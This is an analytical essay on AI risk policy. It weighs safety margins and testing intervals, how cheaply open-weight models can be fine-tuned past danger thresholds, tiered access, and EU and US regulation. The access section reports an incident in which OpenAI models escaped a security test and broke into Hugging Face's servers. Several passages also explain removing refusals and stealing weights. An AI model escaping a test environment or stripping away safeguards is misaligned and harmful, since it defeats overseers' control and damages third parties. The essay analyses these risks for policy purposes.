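Under these assumptions, the chance that someone could bring the model to the threshold is zero for the first six months. It then rises to 10%, reaching 50% after 9.3 months and 100% after 19.6 months. This is again the curve of *p* against *t*, but *t* is now measured from the developer's test and includes time spent waiting for better methods.

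A developer that will accept a 10% chance but not a 50% chance needs stronger safeguards in place within 9.3 months. If testing takes two months and installing safeguards takes one, it has to start the next test about six months after the last one. A developer that wouldn't accept even a 10% chance would have to start the next test three months after the last one.

The same calculation gives the buffer a developer needs for a fixed testing schedule. With a test every six months and three months to respond, the buffer has to last nine months. It must be at least 10^(9/12), or about 5.6, if the yearly gain is tenfold, and about 14.7 if the yearly gain is 36-fold.

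The weakest assumption is that improvements arrive at a steady rate. They can come in jumps, and a single new technique with a gain of 9 would use up a sixfold buffer as soon as it was published. The developer should therefore also retest after important changes, such as the release of much better scaffolding or a much stronger public model that could act as a teacher.

A retest is useful only if the developer can act on the result. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw a feature. It can't do this for a model whose weights are public, so the buffer has to last until the model no longer adds anything to what other tools can do. If that takes two years, a threefold yearly gain requires a ninefold buffer, and a tenfold yearly gain requires a hundredfold buffer.

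### Margins and intervals in developers' policies

Anthropic once had a numerical rule of this kind. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic originally called for a sixfold buffer, 1% of compute for elicitation, and comprehensive tests at least every three months. In October 2024 it replaced the first two figures with general requirements that testers match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further research would affect a model's performance.

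It also lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute if that came sooner. (Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips, so three times the compute and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase.)

In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its most recent tests three days late and said that the three-month limit encouraged rushed elicitation. Its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so in one field it relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

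According to the same review, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step prompting. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. But on many tests in the 2023 survey, step-by-step prompting alone had a gain above 9, more than the entire buffer. The comparison is loose because the survey used older models and different tests, but it shows that a margin for future improvements gives little protection if the evaluator hasn't used existing techniques.

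By May 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the size of the margin to judgement. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, also sets no numerical buffer. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

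This schedule gives Anthropic a regular occasion to reconsider old models. The reports must present evidence about each model's capabilities, but the policy doesn't expressly require Anthropic to repeat earlier tests with newer scaffolding, so a report could meet the deadline and still rely on old scores.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators set an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, meant to warn them if a model might reach that level before they next assess it. The threshold serves the same purpose as the buffer in the example, but Google does not publish a number for it. Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the first version of the framework to May 2024 and the current one, 3.1, to April 2026.

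Google's framework sets no fixed interval for assessing capabilities. Google assesses a new leading model before releasing it outside the company. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and if the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To identify such versions, it checks the model after each post-training run. Under the framework, evaluators should use appropriate scaffolding and enough computing power at the time of the test. Google acknowledges in the framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it does.

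OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

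OpenAI may also have a different kind of margin, because it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra before anyone had shown that the model had crossed the threshold. A developer that strengthens safeguards at that point leaves some room for later improvements, but nobody can tell how much unless it also reports how far the model seemed to be from the threshold.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues criticise safety frameworks for scheduling new assessments around training, which leaves scaffolding changes made between assessments unexamined. This criticism fits Google's checks after post-training runs well, but is less fair to Anthropic, whose reports follow the calendar, and to Google's option of testing more often when progress speeds up. Google also draws on monitoring after release, and OpenAI says it monitors its leading models across most internal and external uses.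 Monitoring might reveal that customers have found a way to get much more out of a closed model, but it can't show what people do with weights they run on their own machines.

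## Using the estimate to decide on release and access

A developer that estimates someone could quickly give its model dangerous capabilities may have good reason to keep the weights private. It may still be able to offer the model to millions of people through a chat window, because a provider that runs the model itself can notice misuse and stop it.

### One estimate, four kinds of access

Suppose a small team has a 60% chance of training a model past a danger threshold, and needs four weeks in total to train it and get what it wants from it. If the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider has a 30% chance each week of noticing the team and closing its account. The team's chance of keeping its account for all four weeks is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

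The table applies these invented numbers to four kinds of access. Tiered access gives certain features, in this case training, only to vetted customers.

| Access | What the team has to manage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Train the model | 60% |
| Fine-tuning service | Train the model and last four weeks | 60% × 24% ≈ 14% |
| Ordinary use | Reach the threshold with prompts and tools alone (say 10%) and last four weeks | 10% × 24% ≈ 2% |
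| Tiered access | Pass the vetting (say 5%), train the model and last four weeks | 5% × 60% × 24% ≈ 0.7% |

A developer that accepts at most a 5% chance would open the model to ordinary users, offer training only to vetted customers and keep the weights private. If half of such teams passed the vetting instead of one in twenty, the chance would rise to 7%, and the developer would have to withdraw the training tier or monitor it better.

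The figures are also based on a team giving up when it loses its account. If the team could come back four times under new names, its chance of succeeding through the fine-tuning service would rise from 14% to about 45%, so a provider needs to recognise returning customers as well as closing accounts.

Uncertainty about the estimate counts more heavily against publishing weights than against hosting the model. A provider that thought the risk was 2% and discovers it is 20% can tighten its monitoring or remove a feature. A developer that has published the weights has permanently lost these options, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. A developer that can't tell whether the risk is 2% or 20% can therefore reasonably host the model and watch what happens, but should publish the weights only if it could accept a 20% risk.

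A developer can learn more before publishing a model by releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay in publishing the weights to cyber risk. The delay was over by late September and gave Z.ai's security partners a few weeks to look for flaws before attackers had the same tool. However, a staged release protects against modification only if the developer is willing to stop before the last stage.

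### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. As the journalists Baptista and Chen explain, Mythos is Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also limits access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

Fable and Mythos need separate estimates even though they have the same underlying abilities. A Fable customer who wants help with an attack has to get past safeguards that Anthropic can monitor and repair. Mythos has no cyber safeguards, so removing them takes no time, and the risk depends on whether Anthropic has vetted the right people and whether anyone has stolen their login details.

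Strict safeguards on the public version also block people with good reasons to ask about attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Tiered access is meant to help such defenders, but a company under attack has little time to apply for it. Providers would have to vet likely defenders in advance, and smaller organisations may not think to apply until they need access.

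### What a thief would get

These arrangements work only while the model runs on the provider's machines, because the filters, the monitoring and the list of vetted customers are separate from the weights. Someone who stole the weights would face none of them and could train away any remaining refusals in hours or days, so stealing Fable would probably be as useful as stealing Mythos.

The developer of a closed model therefore needs the open-weight estimate too, multiplied by the chance of theft:

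P(threshold by *t* through theft) ≈ P(theft) × P(threshold by *t* | weights).

If the small team had a 5% chance of obtaining stolen weights, its chance of success by that route would be 5% × 60% = 3%. That is more than the 2% for ordinary use, so this developer would gain more by improving its security than its filters.

Reuel and colleagues list preventing model theft and building models that resist modification among the open problems in their field. Supporters of open weights sometimes point out that closed models can be stolen, so the risk from a closed model shouldn't be treated as zero. But a 5% chance that one team gets the weights is a much smaller risk than giving them to everyone.

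### What a release adds

In deciding to release gpt-oss, OpenAI relied partly on evidence that other open models were already about as capable in biology. This is the marginal-risk argument that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere, or will soon be able to.

A simple model helps to make the argument precise. By a given date, an actor has a chance *r* of reaching the threshold with the newly released model. The actor also has a chance *m* of getting there by modifying a model that is already public, and a chance *w* of getting there by waiting for someone else to publish a suitable one. If the three are independent, the release adds

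*r* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *w*)

to the actor's chance of success. The table uses invented values for *m* and *w*, and an *r* of 85% throughout.

| Time since the decision | *m* (modifying) | *w* (waiting) | Chance without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 2% | 7% | 79 points |
| 6 months | 20% | 40% | 52% | 41 points |
| 12 months | 30% | 80% | 86% | 12 points |

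The release would give the actor a large advantage for most of the year, although a developer that looked only at the last row might conclude that it hardly matters. The formula somewhat overstates the addition, since a team good enough to modify one model would probably succeed with another.

The value of those months depends on what defenders can do with them. AISI describes the delay before open models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. That makes sense in cybersecurity, where a company can install a patch in days. In biology, vaccines and other defences may take years to develop, so a six-month delay would cover only a small part of the work, though it would still reduce exposure by six months.

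The same numbers also show the difference between marginal and absolute risk. Even if the developer withholds its model, the actor has an 86% chance of reaching the threshold within a year. If that risk is unacceptable, withholding one model won't be enough, and defenders and governments need to act whatever the developer decides.

### How far open models are behind

Estimates of *w* depend on how quickly open models catch up. Researchers usually measure this by finding the closed model that an open model matches on a set of tests, then counting the months between their releases.

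Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the latest figure, from October. In July, AISI compared models only on cybersecurity, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks. One network required a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2.

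| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
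| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

It's hard to tell whether the gap is closing, partly because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figures suggest that open models are catching up in cybersecurity. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025, and Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for cybersecurity is at the upper end of AISI's range.

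AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities and says it probably slightly underestimated them. Someone who fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for hacking might reduce the gap further.

An average in months can hide large differences between skills. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified these results.

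*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the US and British institutes, in which the gap was even wider. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it about 20 times on average. Someone who needed that ability would have gained little from Kimi K3's release, even if its average score was only a few months behind.

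AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the jumps in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Open developers might take much longer to reproduce a new kind of ability than a gradual improvement, or less time if they can train on the closed models' answers.

Open models can partly make up for lower ability by being cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An actor could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which helps on any task that DeepSeek sometimes solves.

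### Waiting or modifying

An actor who wants an ability that only closed models have today can modify a public model or wait for a better one. Waiting takes no money or skill, but measured lags suggest it would take four to seven months, plus hours or days to remove refusals. Modifying is faster if the public model has the ability but refuses to use it, or if a small budget can bring out a latent ability. If the model lacks knowledge that specialists would have to write down, waiting may well be faster, especially for a hobbyist who couldn't produce the training data.

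The actor can also do both, which is why the earlier formula includes *m* and *w*. The curve for a hobbyist facing a hard data problem may stay flat for five months and then jump when someone else publishes a suitable model. An evaluator who considers only modification will miss this possibility and conclude that the hobbyist has almost no chance. For weak actors, the release plans of the leading open-weight developers may matter more than anything the actors do themselves.

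A developer's next model can also be a modification of its last one. In its announcement of GLM-5.3, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days later, on 14 August. So at least one team could get much better hacking ability out of that base within about two months, or somewhat longer if the work began before June.

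Outsiders who downloaded GLM-5.2 couldn't necessarily have turned it into GLM-5.3, since Z.ai had its own training data, software and computing power. But a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed ability that Z.ai was about to draw out of the model. An evaluator who had predicted in June how much a well-resourced team could improve GLM-5.2 in two months could have roughly checked the prediction against GLM-5.3 in August.

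### When small steps add up

Several releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a dangerous-capability test, the threshold is 60, and a rule lets developers release models that score up to 3 points higher than the best open model at the time. After four releases, the best open model could score 62, which is above the threshold, even though every developer followed the rule.

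Developers can also justify their releases by predicting each other's. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to publish next month, both predictions come true because the companies acted on them. A forecast of *w* based on other developers' past releases has this problem.

A defender of the marginal-risk argument can reply that if the fourth developer refuses to release its model, that won't undo the first three releases. Refusing would also deny useful software to people who have no harmful purpose, and the developer might lose customers to a less careful competitor. This reply is sound for a developer acting alone, but it is much weaker as a rule for the whole industry, because if every developer followed it, none would ever have to stop releasing models.

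Comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, as OpenAI's High threshold for biology does, would show the accumulated change. But as the baseline gets older, the comparison is more likely to count against a model for help that people can already get freely elsewhere.

Comparing against a moving baseline helps a single developer judge what its own release would change. Comparing against a fixed one helps regulators, or developers acting together, judge when open models as a group are approaching a level that needs a common response. A developer could publish both figures and state which future releases it has assumed, so that others can check whether those releases happened.

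### The dispute over open weights

The long-running argument over open-weight models became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese ones. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights. It had 77 signatories when Anthropic responded three days later, according to the news site PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed.

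Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes an economic case and a security case for open models. The signatories argue that these models let small companies, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying the highest prices or depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that many independent researchers can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses, while a closed one may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

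Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for tighter controls on chip sales to China and on the large-scale copying of models through their answers.

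Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He mainly disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where an attack might need only widely available materials while the defence takes years.

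The Hugging Face break-in supports the signatories' position on cybersecurity. A closed model carried out the intrusion, another closed model's safeguards hampered the investigation, and an open model helped the victim. But it was one incident, and a trusted customer with access to an unrestricted closed model might have done just as well. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for defenders in biology. The answer may well differ between the two fields, so a single policy for all open models could be wrong in one of them.

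The two sides also differ on when to act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That approach can work for a closed model, which the provider can correct after the first incident. For an open model, it would be too late to correct the version that caused the harm. Amodei's proposal to test before release avoids this problem, but it would achieve little if testers examined only the unmodified model. To inform the release decision, they would have to report how dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning, and how much time and money the fine-tuning takes.

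Concentration of power is a separate concern that no estimate of modification time can resolve. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models. Someone could accept every risk estimate and still prefer open release to keep a few companies from controlling an important technology.

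Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many other signatories sell services built on them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Some companies' positions are also more complicated than the letter suggests. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI supported the letter but didn't join the alliance that Nvidia formed three days later to develop open security tools. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic made a similar case about GLM-5.3 in a report published in late September.

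### Who is responsible for a modified model

Regulators have mostly placed duties on the companies that train models from scratch. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how to address the risks from downstream developers, who modify those models afterwards. A regulator could impose duties on them directly, such as testing modified models for new dangerous capabilities. It could instead require the original developer to limit the risks from modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

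Regulating the people who modify models is difficult because they are numerous, scattered across many countries, and often lack the information about the original model that they would need to assess it. The original developer has that information but can't foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for original developers will be necessary, and that regulators should be ready to add narrow duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

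Legal duties on people who modify models would mainly affect those who intend to obey the law. A biology start-up that retrains an open model might follow a rule to test the modified model before publishing it, but someone who wants the model's help with a weapon won't comply. To limit malicious modification, regulation should apply before the original developer publishes the weights.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach for the most capable models. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious actors could, and to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed and safeguards that might fail. The Code gives no number for the margin. A company about to publish a model's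 weights probably couldn't match a malicious actor's elicitation without fine-tuning the model.

### A cheap modification and a compute-based line

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies an existing model could turn it into a new one and so become a provider with legal duties. Williams and colleagues report that in March 2025 the EU's AI Office expected this to apply to very few modifiers. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

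The figures for gpt-oss-120b show how high that line is. Its original training took 2.1 million H100-hours. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the line is at about 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning run on 300 million tokens used 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and

10²⁴ / (9.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 109,000.

A person could repeat the run 100,000 times and stay below the threshold, which is a third of the compute used for the original training. Reaching it would take 700,000 H100-hours and cost $1.75 million, more than the million-dollar budget described earlier.

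If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold is about 3,600 times the computing used in the fine-tuning run.

In the experiments described earlier, removing refusals, eliciting a latent capability and restoring knowledge that unlearning had suppressed all took far less compute than this threshold. Better scaffolding needs no training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. A compute threshold also doesn't distinguish a harmless modification from a dangerous one that uses the same amount of compute.

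The line does have practical advantages. People make thousands of modified models, most of them harmless, and a strict test could burden a student who teaches a model to summarise medical notes. It is also much easier to establish how much computing a modification used than whether it made the model dangerous. The line is a reasonable way to identify who has done enough work to count as the maker of a new model, but a modification below it may still be dangerous.

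A test based on capability would match the risk better. A regulator could, for instance, require an assessment from anyone who publishes a model specially trained in virology or hacking, whatever the training cost. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide which training counts and find the people who do it. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many stages of modification in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm.

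### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by postponing part of the training. A company must also publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of such a model. The wording doesn't make entirely clear whether an outsider who fine-tunes another company's model with little compute has "trained" a model above the threshold.

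For gpt-oss-120b the question doesn't arise, since its original training used about a thirtieth of that amount.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models trained on a leading model's answers, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Even the original clause would not have covered cheap training on a stronger model's answers, because fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a modest set of examples costs a tiny fraction of $5 million.

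The federal government has asked less of open models than of closed ones. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones. Exempting models for being open would remove from review the ones that outsiders can modify most freely. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still hadn't published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

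Export controls are another option. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Limits on chip sales could slow the training of the next large model, but they would do almost nothing to stop someone who can modify an existing model in an afternoon on a single rented chip.

By November the administration was discussing a milder measure. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. The plan would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials had not restricted the models. Disclosure might persuade some businesses to switch suppliers, but it wouldn't affect how quickly anyone could modify a downloaded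 copy.

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI would take and thought the states might move faster.
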